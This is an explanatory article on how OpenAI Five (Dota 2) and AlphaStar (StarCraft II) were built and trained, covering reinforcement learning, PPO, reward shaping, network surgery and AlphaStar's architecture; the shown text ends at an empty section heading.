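# OpenAI Five and AlphaStar: how game-playing AI grew in data, computing power and complexity

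## What are OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, and how are they complex?

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are computer programs that learned to play commercial video games and reached professional level in 2019. OpenAI, an American AI company, built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. Both programs are neural networks that improved mainly by playing enormous numbers of games, and they needed far larger training systems than most earlier game-playing programs. AI researchers had used games as test problems for decades, with landmarks in backgammon in 1992, chess in 1997 and Go in 2016. Researchers turned to Dota 2 and StarCraft II because matches are long and fast-paced, and each side can see only part of the game.

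### The two games

Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, sets two teams of five players against each other on a square map. Each team defends a base in one corner and wins by destroying the "ancient", the central building of the other team's base. Every player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Streams of weak soldiers that no player controls march towards the enemy base, and players kill them for gold, which they spend on items that make their heroes stronger. A match takes about 45 minutes. The rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and Valve keeps changing them.

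StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is usually played competitively by two people against each other. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings and call for different strategies. A player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources that the player uses to make buildings, soldiers and new technologies. A player who loses every building loses the game. Unlike a Dota 2 player, who controls one hero, a StarCraft player manages an economy and commands an army of up to hundreds of units in real time.

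### What the agents achieved

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI (2019) said this was the first time an AI had beaten the world champions of an esport. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) give the full account in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They note that the game was slightly reduced, because the program could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes and a few items that let one player control several units were banned. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, mistakenly place the win at The International 2018, Dota 2's annual championship, where OpenAI Five lost both its games.

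AlphaStar played anonymously against ordinary opponents on Battle.net, Blizzard's public matchmaking service. It reached Grandmaster, the highest of seven leagues, with each of the three races. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, the comparison group was the 90,000 players in the European region.

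OpenAI Five beat the best team in the world in one match, whereas AlphaStar showed that it could beat nearly everyone it was likely to meet. Some players were still better than AlphaStar. Its best rating, with Protoss, was 6,275, while Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, had a rating of 6,336 at the time.

### How such an agent learns

Each program is an agent that repeatedly receives an observation of the game and returns an action. Each of these cycles is called a timestep. The agent's policy is the function that takes everything observed so far and assigns a probability to each possible next action. In both programs the policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Anyone with a copy of the parameters can run the agent. OpenAI Five has about 159 million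 parameters. AlphaStar has 139 million, but it needs only 55 million to play and uses the rest in training.

Reinforcement learning sets the parameters by trial and error. The designers choose a reward, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the training algorithm makes actions that lead to reward more probable. Since an action can pay off much later, the quantity to maximize is the sum of all the rewards still to come, usually with distant ones scaled down:

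R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, a reward counts the same no matter when it arrives.

Waiting for R before judging each action would be slow and noisy, so both agents also train a value function, a second output that predicts R from the current situation. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so that the value function estimates the chance of winning. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the few seconds after the agent attacks, the attack went better than expected, and the algorithm raises the probability of attacking in similar situations. If the estimate falls to 0.4 instead, the algorithm lowers that probability. The value function is used only to judge actions during training, so the policy can play without it.

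The agent also needs opponents. In self-play, it plays against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents get stronger as it does. OpenAI Five learned this way, without studying recordings of human games. AlphaStar began with imitation learning. Its network receives a situation from a recorded human game and predicts what the player did next, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the player's actual choice more probable. AlphaStar then trained by reinforcement learning against other agents.

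### How the games compare with chess and Go

The figures below for chess, Go and Dota 2 come from Berner and colleagues, and those for StarCraft II from Vinyals and colleagues.

| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation at each step | about 1,000 values | about 6,000 values | about 16,000 values | up to 512 units with their attributes, plus a 128 × 128 map |
| Choices per step | about 35 | about 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 per hero | about 10²⁶ |
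| Steps per game | about 80 | about 150 | about 20,000 | thousands |
| Hidden information | none | none | most of the map out of a team's sight | most of the map out of a player's sight |

The differences in the row on choices look the most dramatic, but they are also the most doubtful because they depend on how the designers encode an action. An AlphaStar action specifies one of several hundred action types, any subset of the player's units to carry it out, a target, and the time of the next observation. With fifty units, the subsets alone number about 10¹⁵, though many of these choices barely differ in effect, as Vinyals and colleagues point out. The Dota 2 figure covers only one hero at a time. Five heroes acting together have between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁴ joint choices, which is much nearer to the StarCraft figure. In 2018 OpenAI put the average number of choices for one hero at about 1,000.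 The row therefore supports the claim that both video games offer vastly more options than Go, but it doesn't support ranking one video game above the other.

Step counts also need care, because a step can mean a frame of the game or a decision by the agent. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, so it makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. Li and colleagues list about 81,000 steps for Dota 2 and 14,400 for StarCraft II, but those are frames, and the agent makes no decision on most of them.

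### The problems these features create

Both agents need memory because, unlike in chess, some of the information that matters is hidden. In StarCraft II, for example, a scout may glimpse an enemy army and then die. The army's units then vanish from AlphaStar's list of visible units, although they are still there. Both agents use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of neural network that carries a list of numbers, its state, from each timestep to the next. At every timestep it combines the new observation with the old state to make an updated state, and learned "gates" set how much of the old content remains. The state can therefore keep a trace of what the scout saw for as long as it is useful. In OpenAI Five, the LSTM accounts for 84% of all parameters. Its designers also reduced how much the LSTM has to remember by having the observation repeat what was last visible of an enemy hero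 that has disappeared from view.

Long games make it hard to assign credit. If the only reward comes at the end of a Dota 2 match, the algorithm has to work out which of some 20,000 actions deserve it. Most of them hardly matter. OpenAI, describing the project in 2018, contrasted routine orders to move with the occasional use of a teleport, which can change the strategic situation, and with strategies that take a whole game to unfold. The discount factor determines how far back credit can reach. Berner and colleagues express this as a horizon,

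H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. A γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of only 13 seconds, so an agent trained with it would have little reason to prepare for a fight a minute away. A γ of 0.9993 gives about three minutes. When the team took a skilled agent trained at three minutes and resumed training with horizons of six to twelve minutes, it won more often, though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. That is decent evidence that the algorithm really can connect actions with results several minutes later. It did have help, since OpenAI Five also received smaller rewards along the way for things like gaining gold and killing enemies. Having five heroes on a team adds a further difficulty, because a good outcome for the team does not reveal which hero brought it about.

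Exploration is another difficulty. Trial and error only works if the agent sometimes tries the right thing, and early in training its actions are close to random. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might be better, but building and using them well takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. The agent's first clumsy attempts lose games, so reinforcement learning discourages them, and the agent never learns what aircraft can do. DeepMind used human data to address this problem. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019) says that without prior knowledge there would be almost no chance of finding successful strategies, and reports that imitation alone produced an agent better than 84% of active players.

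OpenAI instead varied the game. Dota 2 has a powerful neutral monster called Roshan, which agents could not beat early in training. By the time they were strong enough, they had already learned to avoid it. OpenAI therefore randomized Roshan's health in training games, sometimes setting it close to zero, so that even a weak agent could occasionally kill it and collect the reward. OpenAI's success suggests that human recordings are one way to solve the exploration problem and not a general requirement, but Dota 2 and StarCraft II differ enough that it does not prove AlphaStar could have done without them.

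Strategies can also beat one another in circles. In chess, a player who beats a strong opponent will usually beat a weak one too. StarCraft II is closer to rock-paper-scissors, a comparison DeepMind made when it first presented the program in January 2019, in an earlier post also titled *AlphaStar* (2019). An agent in self-play that favours rock will lose to a copy that switches to paper, which will lose to scissors, which will lose to rock. Training can continue this way indefinitely, with every new version beating the last and none getting better overall. This happens because of forgetting, in which the parameters that encoded a good answer to an old strategy change once no opponent plays that strategy.

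These circles also appear in practice. Among the almost 900 agents saved during AlphaStar's training, across all three races, Vinyals and colleagues counted around three million trios in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70% of the time. Nearly all of these trios included an agent trained specifically to find weaknesses in others. Only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents, which were meant to play well against everybody. Both projects guard against circling by bringing back old opponents. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against its past versions, and AlphaStar used a more elaborate scheme called league training.

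### Why neither agent searches ahead

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go in 2016, also had a policy and a value function, but it chose moves using Monte Carlo tree search rather than relying on its policy alone. From the current position, it simulated many possible continuations, estimated how good the resulting positions were, and played the move that came out best. The search made the program much stronger than its network alone.

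Search works in Go because the program knows the exact position, the rules determine exactly what follows from each move, there are only a few hundred moves to consider, and the opponent waits. Dota 2 and StarCraft II meet none of these conditions. A program that can't see the enemy army can't compute what happens when it attacks. Vinyals and colleagues explain that AlphaStar does without search because the available models of the game are imperfect, and its approach avoids depending on one. Li and colleagues also contrast board-game programs, which can stop and calculate, with real-time agents that must respond within milliseconds. Looking a few steps ahead would also reveal very little, since two OpenAI Five decisions cover only about a quarter of a second, while two moves in Go can change the position a good deal. To look ten seconds ahead, the program would have to branch through 75 decisions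 for every hero.

Search can still work in games with hidden information. Poker programs have used it successfully, but poker has few actions and short hands. OpenAI Five used search only to pick heroes before a match, and its policy played the match without it. Picking heroes is the one part of Dota 2 that resembles a board game, because the teams take turns in full view of each other. With 17 heroes there are only 4,900,896 possible pairs of line-ups, so OpenAI had the network estimate the chance of winning for all of them in advance. A small program then worked backwards through the possible picks to find the best one.

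### Five senses of "complex"

People call these systems complex and mean quite different things by it. This account keeps five meanings apart.

The table above describes the complexity of the game, which is the same whether or not a program plays it. Li and colleagues propose rating it on five scales: how much an agent can observe, the size of the observation, the number of actions, how rarely rewards arrive, and how many agents take part. Dota 2 and StarCraft II both rate near the top. The complexity of the network is the number of its parameters and the variety of its parts. The complexity of the training procedure is the number of stages, kinds of opponent, hand-chosen rewards and mid-course changes needed to produce the agent. The data are the games the agent learned from, both its own and any recorded from human play. The computing budget is the amount of arithmetic that training required.

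An experiment by OpenAI shows that the difficulty of the game, the size of the network, the amount of data and computing power, and the complexity of the training procedure need not rise together. OpenAI Five trained for ten months while its designers expanded the network, added observations and actions, and adapted the agent to new versions of Dota 2. They made more than twenty such changes without restarting training. After the match against OG, they trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game with the final network. The training procedure was much simpler, with no such changes and only four settings that varied during training. Rerun used about 20% as much computing power as OpenAI Five and learned from correspondingly less play, yet it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

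The 20% figure understates the resources needed to build a champion Dota 2 program from scratch, because Rerun began with a design that had taken ten months of trial and error to find. Berner and colleagues state explicitly that Rerun could not have existed without that work.

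## How does OpenAI Five work?

OpenAI Five plays Dota 2 with five copies of one neural network, one for each hero on its team. The copies have the same parameters but can act differently because each has its own LSTM state and an extra input that identifies its hero.

### From the game to an action

At each timestep, which is every fourth frame of the game, each copy of the network receives 14,534 numbers and yes/no values and 1,200 categorical values, such as the name of an item. Most of these values describe units. The observation has room for five heroes, 30 creeps (soldiers that no player controls), 21 buildings, 30 wards (objects that players place to watch an area) and one courier per team, plus 15 neutral monsters, for a total of 189 units. For each unit, the network receives information such as its position, speed, attack damage and health over the last 16 timesteps.

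The program reads these values from the game software, not from the screen. Drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing power the project needed, and OpenAI wanted to study strategy, not vision. This gives the program an advantage, because it gets all the values at once, while a human has to click through menus to check them. Berner and colleagues acknowledge the difference but doubt that it greatly distorts the comparison with human players.

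The network then has to turn the observation into a single list of numbers, even though heroes carry different numbers of items and units keep appearing and dying. OpenAI (2018) released a diagram that shows how the June 2018 network did this. For each item, the network looks up an embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the item's name. It adds details such as how many uses remain and passes the result through two small layers. It then combines all of a hero's items by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each position. If two items come out as (3, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0), the pooled result is (3, 2, 1). The number of items doesn't affect the length of the result, and their order doesn't matter. The network treats abilities and temporary effects the same way, joins the pooled results to the unit's other details, and then pools whole groups of units, such as enemy heroes.

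The final list goes into the LSTM, a single layer of 4,096 units. In June 2018 OpenAI said that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel. The final design has something close to one, since the five copies max-pool a quarter of their lists with each other just before the LSTM. This can convey little new information, because the copies' inputs differ only in a few things, such as the terrain near each hero and the hero's previous action.

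The network builds an action out of parts, starting with a primary action such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. Hand-written filters remove most of the impossible actions, like casting a spell that is still recharging. In the games against OG, they left 8.1 options on average. The network assigns each option a probability and draws one accordingly. It also outputs a target unit, a point on a 9 × 9 grid, and a delay of up to three frames. Attacks use the target unit, while moves use the grid point instead. The agent never learned to do anything useful with the delay.

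The game runs on for another four frames while the network calculates, so each action responds to the previous observation. The agent therefore takes between 167 and 267 milliseconds to react to a surprise, 217 on average. The June 2018 version took 80 milliseconds. People take about 250 milliseconds in laboratory tests and probably longer in a real match.

### What the designers scripted or left out

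Simple hand-written rules still made some decisions when OpenAI Five beat OG:

- which items each hero buys, and in what order
- which of a hero's abilities to improve as the hero gains levels
- which items to carry ready for use and which to keep in reserve
- what the courier does, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes

The network did not control every action, mostly for historical reasons. The designers first gave it control of a few actions and gradually added more, stopping once the program could beat champions. Berner and colleagues expect that it would have played better if it had controlled the rest. OpenAI Five did not learn to buy items, for example, although that is part of Dota strategy.

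OpenAI Five learned without human games, with one exception in its shopping lists. During training, the program randomly changed each hero's list so that the agent would meet opponents with unfamiliar equipment, and it chose the substitutes from the items that people usually buy for that hero.

OpenAI restricted the game to 17 heroes partly for lack of time. In April 2019 it reported that it had trained for several weeks with up to 25. OpenAI Five's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to be ready for the match against OG. OpenAI also dropped an eighteenth hero, Lich, whose abilities had changed in a game update.

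In a later small-scale experiment, Berner and colleagues found that early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, and they suggest that a full-scale agent might need only about 20% more training. That seems optimistic, because the problems in the trial with 25 heroes appeared at a high level of play, which the small experiment never reached.

### The training loop

Training splits the work among four groups of machines. Rollout machines run the games on ordinary processors. At each timestep they send observations to forward-pass machines, whose graphics processors (GPUs) run the policy on about 60 observations at a time and send back actions. After every 256 timesteps, or 34 seconds of game time, a rollout machine sends a record of what happened to the optimizer GPUs.

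Each optimizer keeps these records in a buffer, draws random 16-timestep samples from it, and calculates how the parameters should change to make good actions more likely. The optimizers average the changes they calculate and all apply the same update. Every 32 updates, they publish a new version of the parameters to a central store called the controller, where the forward-pass machines fetch it.

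The parameters therefore change in the middle of a game. In an early design, they stayed fixed during each game, and rollout machines sent only complete games. A game can take two hours because the machines run each one at half speed, which lets them run more than twice as many at once. By the time the data arrived, the policy had been updated thousands of times, and learning from the old data was often useless or harmful. Even a few minutes' delay slows learning, so the final system sends short pieces and fetches new parameters about once a minute.

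### How the parameters change

The optimizers use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from OpenAI. The team also considered other methods, but PPO was the first to show any progress. PPO deals with a weakness of trial-and-error learning. If an attack turns out better than the value function predicted, the algorithm should make attacking more likely, but one result is weak evidence, and a large change can ruin a working policy.

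Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit the change with a formula. For each recorded action, let A be the advantage, meaning how much better things went than predicted. Let q be the action's probability under the new parameters divided by its probability when the agent took it. PPO adjusts the parameters to increase the average of

min( q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

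where "clip" forces q to stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. OpenAI Five uses ε = 0.2. Suppose the agent attacked when the probability of attacking was 0.10, and A is positive. Raising the probability to 0.12 makes q equal to 1.2. Going further gains nothing, so the algorithm has no reason to do it. If A is negative, there is likewise nothing to gain from going below 0.08.

The minimum matters when a probability has moved the wrong way. If the probability of the good attack has dropped to 0.05, q is 0.5. The formula then uses 0.5 × A instead of the clipped 0.8 × A, so training can still raise the probability.

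Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82 on average. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, because training on one task made the robot far worse than random.

OpenAI Five also gets a small bonus for keeping its probabilities spread out. Without the bonus, the agent can settle too early on a mediocre way of playing.

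### The reward

OpenAI Five's ultimate aim is to win, but its reward covers much more than winning. Team members wrote the list at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota, and changed it little afterwards. These are some of the entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
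| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | the hero concerned |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero concerned |

The −0.6 penalty for killing an enemy only reduces the total reward for a kill, because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which are rewarded separately. More strikingly, destroying a barracks earns a larger reward than winning the game. The designers were relying on the things they rewarded to go along with winning, and mostly they did.

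The training program adjusts these raw rewards. It subtracts the enemy team's average from each hero's reward, which makes the game zero-sum, meaning that whatever one team gains, the other loses. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could learn to leave each other alone while both collect gold. The program also shrinks later rewards, because heroes grow so strong that the end of a match would otherwise dominate the learning. It multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for every ten minutes played, so gold gained at 30 minutes counts for about 22% of its original value.

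A setting called team spirit, written τ, determines how far the heroes share their rewards:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing, a τ of 0.3 gives that hero 0.76 and the others 0.06 each. A τ of 1 gives everyone 0.2. Sharing all rewards matches the real goal, since the team wins or loses together, but it also rewards heroes for things they had nothing to do with. Low values of τ worked better early in training. OpenAI Five started at 0.3 and ended at 1.

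Berner and colleagues tested how much this hand-made reward mattered in a small experiment that rewarded only winning and losing. They measured skill with the TrueSkill rating system, on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 105, and the version that beat OG 254. The agent reached 155, though it learned much more slowly than with the full reward. So the detailed reward isn't necessary for learning to play reasonably well. It is still unclear whether an agent could become a champion without it, because 155 is far below 254.

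### Choosing opponents

The agent plays against its latest version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest. The older versions come from an archive that gains a new member every ten versions. Each member has a score, and those with higher scores play more often. An old version's score drops when the current agent beats it but doesn't change when it wins, so most of the older opponents the agent faces are ones that can still beat it.

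Old versions of the agent still don't play much like humans. In March 2017 an early OpenAI program for one-against-one Dota could beat other programs but played poorly against people. It began to beat people after the designers randomized the units' health, speed and starting level in training. OpenAI Five's training included these variations and added more.

At least one of the additions was probably unnecessary. At one stage the agents had learned to move as a group of five along one of the map's three main paths, fighting whatever they met and giving up the gold on the other two. The designers therefore assigned heroes to particular paths at random and penalized them for leaving. They later tested training without this rule and found little difference.

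### Looking minutes ahead

Rewards in Dota can arrive minutes after the actions that earned them, but the optimizers learn from 34-second pieces of a game. At the end of each piece, they use the value function's prediction in place of the rewards that come later. The value function first learns which positions lead to victory from the final 34 seconds of games. Its predictions are then useful at the end of the previous 34 seconds, so it can learn from those too, and so on back towards the start.

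The discount factor γ sets how far ahead these predictions reach. In 2018 OpenAI described this reach as a half-life, the delay after which a reward counts for half as much. It raised the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes during one training run. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second. OpenAI had expected such long games to need a new kind of algorithm, perhaps one that planned at several levels, and was surprised that PPO worked.

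In support of this, Berner and colleagues found that a skilled agent improved when they lengthened its horizon. They also kept training one copy at the original three-minute horizon to separate the effect of a longer horizon from that of extra training.

The longest horizons look less important in light of Rerun, the agent that OpenAI later trained from scratch. OpenAI Five finished with a horizon of 14 minutes, but Rerun became the better player with a horizon that never exceeded six minutes.

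### Surgery

While OpenAI Five was training, between 30 June 2018 and 22 April 2019, its designers changed the network or the game about every two weeks. Each change could alter the size or meaning of the network's inputs, so that the old parameters no longer fitted. Because a full training run took months, OpenAI modified the trained network and continued training it, instead of starting again as is usual. It called this process surgery.

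In the simplest case, the designers want a larger network that behaves exactly like the old one:

π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

Here π is the old policy and π̂ is the new one. Suppose one layer computes y = W₁x + B₁ and the next computes z = W₂y + B₂. To add units to y, surgery extends the arrays as follows:

Ŵ₁ = [W₁ ; R]   B̂₁ = [B₁ ; R]   Ŵ₂ = [W₂ , 0]

R stands for new random numbers. A semicolon adds rows underneath, and a comma adds columns alongside. The new units therefore have random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights.

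A layer with one unit is small enough to work by hand. Let y = 3x + 1 and z = 2y − 4. If x is 2, then y is 7 and z is 10. Now add a second unit with a random weight of 0.5 and a random bias of −0.2. Its output is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.8. Its outgoing weight is 0, so

z = 2 × 7 + 0 × 0.8 − 4 = 10,

exactly as before. The same is true for any x.

The new unit can still learn. A small increase in its outgoing weight raises z by 0.8 times that increase, so if a larger z would be better, the first update makes the weight positive. The unit's incoming weights then affect z too, so training starts to adjust them.

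This would not work if the incoming weights and the bias were also zero. The unit would output 0, and changing any one of its weights would have no effect, so training would never change them. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) derives this result for networks in general. Random incoming weights also make the new units different from each other, which matters because identical units would receive identical updates and remain identical.

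Berner and colleagues describe this as a special case of the method in *Net2Net* (2015), which widens a layer by duplicating units without changing what the network computes. Zeroing the outgoing weights is still standard practice, according to *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026), a paper on enlarging trained networks.

New observations need a slightly different condition, because the old and new networks no longer receive the same input. What stays the same is the state of the game, s. If E is the program that turns this state into an observation, surgery requires

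π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s)) for every state s.

The designers do this by giving the new inputs weights of zero. When they added three timers for events on the map, for example, the agent at first played as if the timers did not exist.

Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, partly automated the work. Their program traces which inputs interact with which parameters in the old and new networks, then compares the results to find which parameters it can copy and where new ones must go. When they added 12 features per hero to the network that had beaten OG, the program transferred 98.68% of the parameters in about 38 seconds.

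The list of successful surgeries also records how the network grew:

| Date | Change | Parameters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2018 | Training starts | 43.4 million |
| 18 August 2018 | One courier per team | 43.8 million |
| 26 August 2018 | LSTM grows from 2,048 to 4,096 units | 156.7 million |
| 14 December 2018 | New actions and observations, including buyback | 157.7 million |
| 5 April 2019 | Dota 2 version 7.21 | 158.5 million |

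Three days after OpenAI Five lost at The International, OpenAI doubled the number of units in the model's LSTM. This added 113 million parameters, while all other changes combined added about 2 million. The increase was so large because every LSTM unit connects to every other, so doubling the units quadruples those connections.

OpenAI could not perform this step exactly. Information passes straight through an ordinary layer, but an LSTM feeds its output back into itself at the next timestep, so the new units' outputs return to the old units. Berner and colleagues write that random new weights would therefore have disturbed the agent's play, while zeros would have left the new units identical to one another. They used random values much smaller than the existing weights, choosing the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating.

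In theory, there seems to be a way around the problem. The connections from old units to new ones could start at random values, while those from new units to old ones, and to the rest of the network, start at zero. The old units would then behave exactly as before. *Towards Training Recurrent Neural Networks for Lifelong Learning* (2018) applied *Net2Net*-style widening to networks with memory at around the same time, so the obstacle may have been more practical than mathematical.

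Some changes affected the game itself, and no choice of network weights could cancel their effect. For example, a script at first controlled buyback, which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately. When the designers handed control to the network all at once, the network used buyback badly, and the agent began adapting its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it. Introducing changes gradually worked better. The designers started with none of the training games and slowly increased the share to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and tried again more slowly.

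Surgery could add parts but rarely remove them. When an observation became obsolete, the designers often had to leave it in place and set it to a constant. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that surgery also can't convert a network into just any other design, for example from one without memory to one with it. Many of OpenAI's attempts at surgery failed.

Even so, surgery saved a lot of time. The training games switched to Valve's version 7.21d eight days before the match against OG, far too late to start again. Raiman and colleagues estimate that retraining for two months after each of 20 major surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of ten. This overstates the savings, because nobody would have restarted 20 times. Berner and colleagues make the same comparison but call it naive, and say that without surgery they would probably have made fewer changes.

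### Rerun

OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, to check how much time and computing power surgery had saved. Training began on 18 May 2019. Berner and colleagues give the end date as 12 June in the body of their paper and 12 July in an appendix. They also say that Rerun took two months, which fits only the July date.

Four settings changed during the run. Team spirit rose from 0.3 to 0.8 and the horizon from three minutes to six, while the designers cut the bonus for randomness and the learning rate (the size of each update) to a tenth of their starting values. OpenAI Five had a much messier history, with its designers adjusting settings by hand whenever progress stalled. Just before The International, they changed the learning rate frantically, a practice the team later called "designing skyscrapers".

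Rerun used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of optimization compute, compared with 770 ± 50 for OpenAI Five by the time of the match. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, and optimization compute excludes the compute used to play the games.) Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

Rerun was trained only once, but its 98% win rate against the original is unlikely to be due to luck. Across four small training runs with identical settings, ratings varied by about two TrueSkill points. An 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of about eight points, and 98% to a larger one. It is less clear why the original fell behind.

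Long training on a changing task may have made the network worse at learning, a problem researchers call plasticity loss. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that it is widespread when the task changes during training with on-policy methods such as PPO. OpenAI Five's training fits that description well, but this doesn't prove that the agent lost plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) notes that the precise cause of plasticity loss is unknown, which makes it hard to tell directly whether a network has lost plasticity.

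Leftovers from old designs are another possibility, and there is some direct evidence for this. The network contained 128 parameters from an abandoned experiment with team spirit. They had no useful function, but surgery could not easily remove them. While investigating a failed surgery, a team member found that setting them to zero made the agent win about 55% of its games against the unmodified version. Berner and colleagues think that training had missed this improvement because the change raised the win rate but not the detailed reward. One leftover with so small an effect can't account for a 98% win rate, though several might have added up.

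Adding parts of the game gradually also appears to have avoided a problem with Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies. The item caused no trouble when the designers added it late in OpenAI Five's training. When they repeated the training with everything available from the start, agents got worse once they began to use the item, and they kept improving only when the designers banned it.

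Rerun is still good evidence that OpenAI Five's strength did not come from the long chain of modifications. Once the design was settled, a network could reach a higher level without passing through any of the earlier versions. Surgery helped the team find that design by giving them a skilled agent on which to test each new idea, including features that matter only in expert play. Berner and colleagues similarly see little need for surgery when the environment is finished and well understood from the start.

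## How does AlphaStar work?

AlphaStar consists of three neural networks with the same design, one for each race. Each network controls its side's economy and army by itself, so DeepMind built it from several specialized parts.

### How the network reads the game

An observation has three components: a list of up to 512 units, with details such as type, owner, position and health; 128 × 128 maps that show features such as terrain height and where units can walk or build; and single numbers, such as the player's resources and count of idle workers. A different part of the network processes each component.

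The list of units has no natural order, and its length keeps changing. What a unit can do also depends on the units around it, since a soldier facing a tank alone is in more trouble than one with twenty companions. AlphaStar processes the list with a transformer, a kind of network first developed for language. For every unit, the transformer computes three short lists of numbers called a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v). To find out how much unit j matters to unit i, it multiplies i's query by j's key, position by position, and adds up the products. It turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, and blends the values accordingly. Leaving out a scaling factor, the calculation is

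new description of unit i = wᵢ₁v₁ + wᵢ₂v₂ + …, where wᵢⱼ is proportional to e^(qᵢ·kⱼ)

If a soldier's scores for a tank, another soldier and a distant worker are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. After a few rounds, each unit's description reflects its situation as well as its own properties. The max-pooling in OpenAI Five also handles lists of any length, but it never compares units in pairs.

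A residual network processes the maps. Its layers are convolutional, meaning they compute each cell's new value from that cell and its neighbours. This suits terrain, where it matters what lies next to what. "Residual" means that each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, which makes networks with many layers easier to train.

The unit list and the maps describe the same battlefield, but the list gives each unit's position only as a pair of numbers. Vinyals and colleagues introduced scatter connections to combine them. The network compresses the transformer's description of each unit to 32 numbers and writes them into the map at the unit's position. The residual network can then take into account, for example, that the units at the top of a ramp are tanks.

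The outputs of all three parts go into an LSTM, which provides the memory needed to play a game with hidden information. According to Yekun's *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (2019), the LSTM has three layers of 384 units each.

It is unclear how much AlphaStar's skill depends on this memory. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained an improved version of the network entirely on recorded human games, and most of their results come from agents without memory. An agent with a memory also needs to gather information worth remembering. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) concluded from AlphaStar's published games that it rarely scouts effectively. Their agent, built at the Chinese company Tencent, has an extra component that learns to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings. Every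 30 seconds, the agent receives a reward if scouting has improved the prediction. They report that this led to better scouting and stronger play.

### How the network builds an action

AlphaStar chooses an action one part at a time. It first picks the type of action, then how long to wait before looking at the game again, then whether the order should wait behind earlier ones, then which units should carry it out, and finally a target. Each choice depends on the ones before it. Leaving out the queueing choice, the probability of a whole action is

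π(action) = π(type) × π(delay | type) × π(units | type, delay) × π(target | type, delay, units)

where the bar means "given".

Suppose attacking with a tank and constructing a building with a worker look equally good. If the network chose the action type and the unit independently, half of its actions would make no sense, such as constructing a building with a tank. If it chooses the type first, it can give the tank a high probability for attacking and zero for building. This also means the network doesn't need a separate output for each of roughly 10²⁶ possible actions.

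A pointer network selects units directly from those in the observation, because a player's units change from moment to moment and an ordinary output layer has a fixed list of options. The network computes a query from the decisions made so far, compares it with a key for each unit, and draws one unit from the resulting probabilities. It then updates the query and draws again, up to 64 times. For a target on the ground, another part of the network enlarges a coarse map, the reverse of what the map reader does, until it can choose a point on a 256 × 256 grid.

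The delay lets AlphaStar skip moments when it doesn't need to act. It waits 370 milliseconds on average and sometimes several seconds. Games therefore take far fewer steps, which helps with learning over long periods. Mathieu and colleagues similarly shortened recorded games by a factor of 12 by keeping only the moments when the player acted. But AlphaStar can react late if something unexpected happens while it waits.

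AlphaStar has one value function for winning and one for each of several additional rewards. These functions are used only in training, which is partly why AlphaStar has 139 million parameters but needs only 55 million to play. They also receive the opponent's observations, which the policy never gets.

### What each part of the network adds

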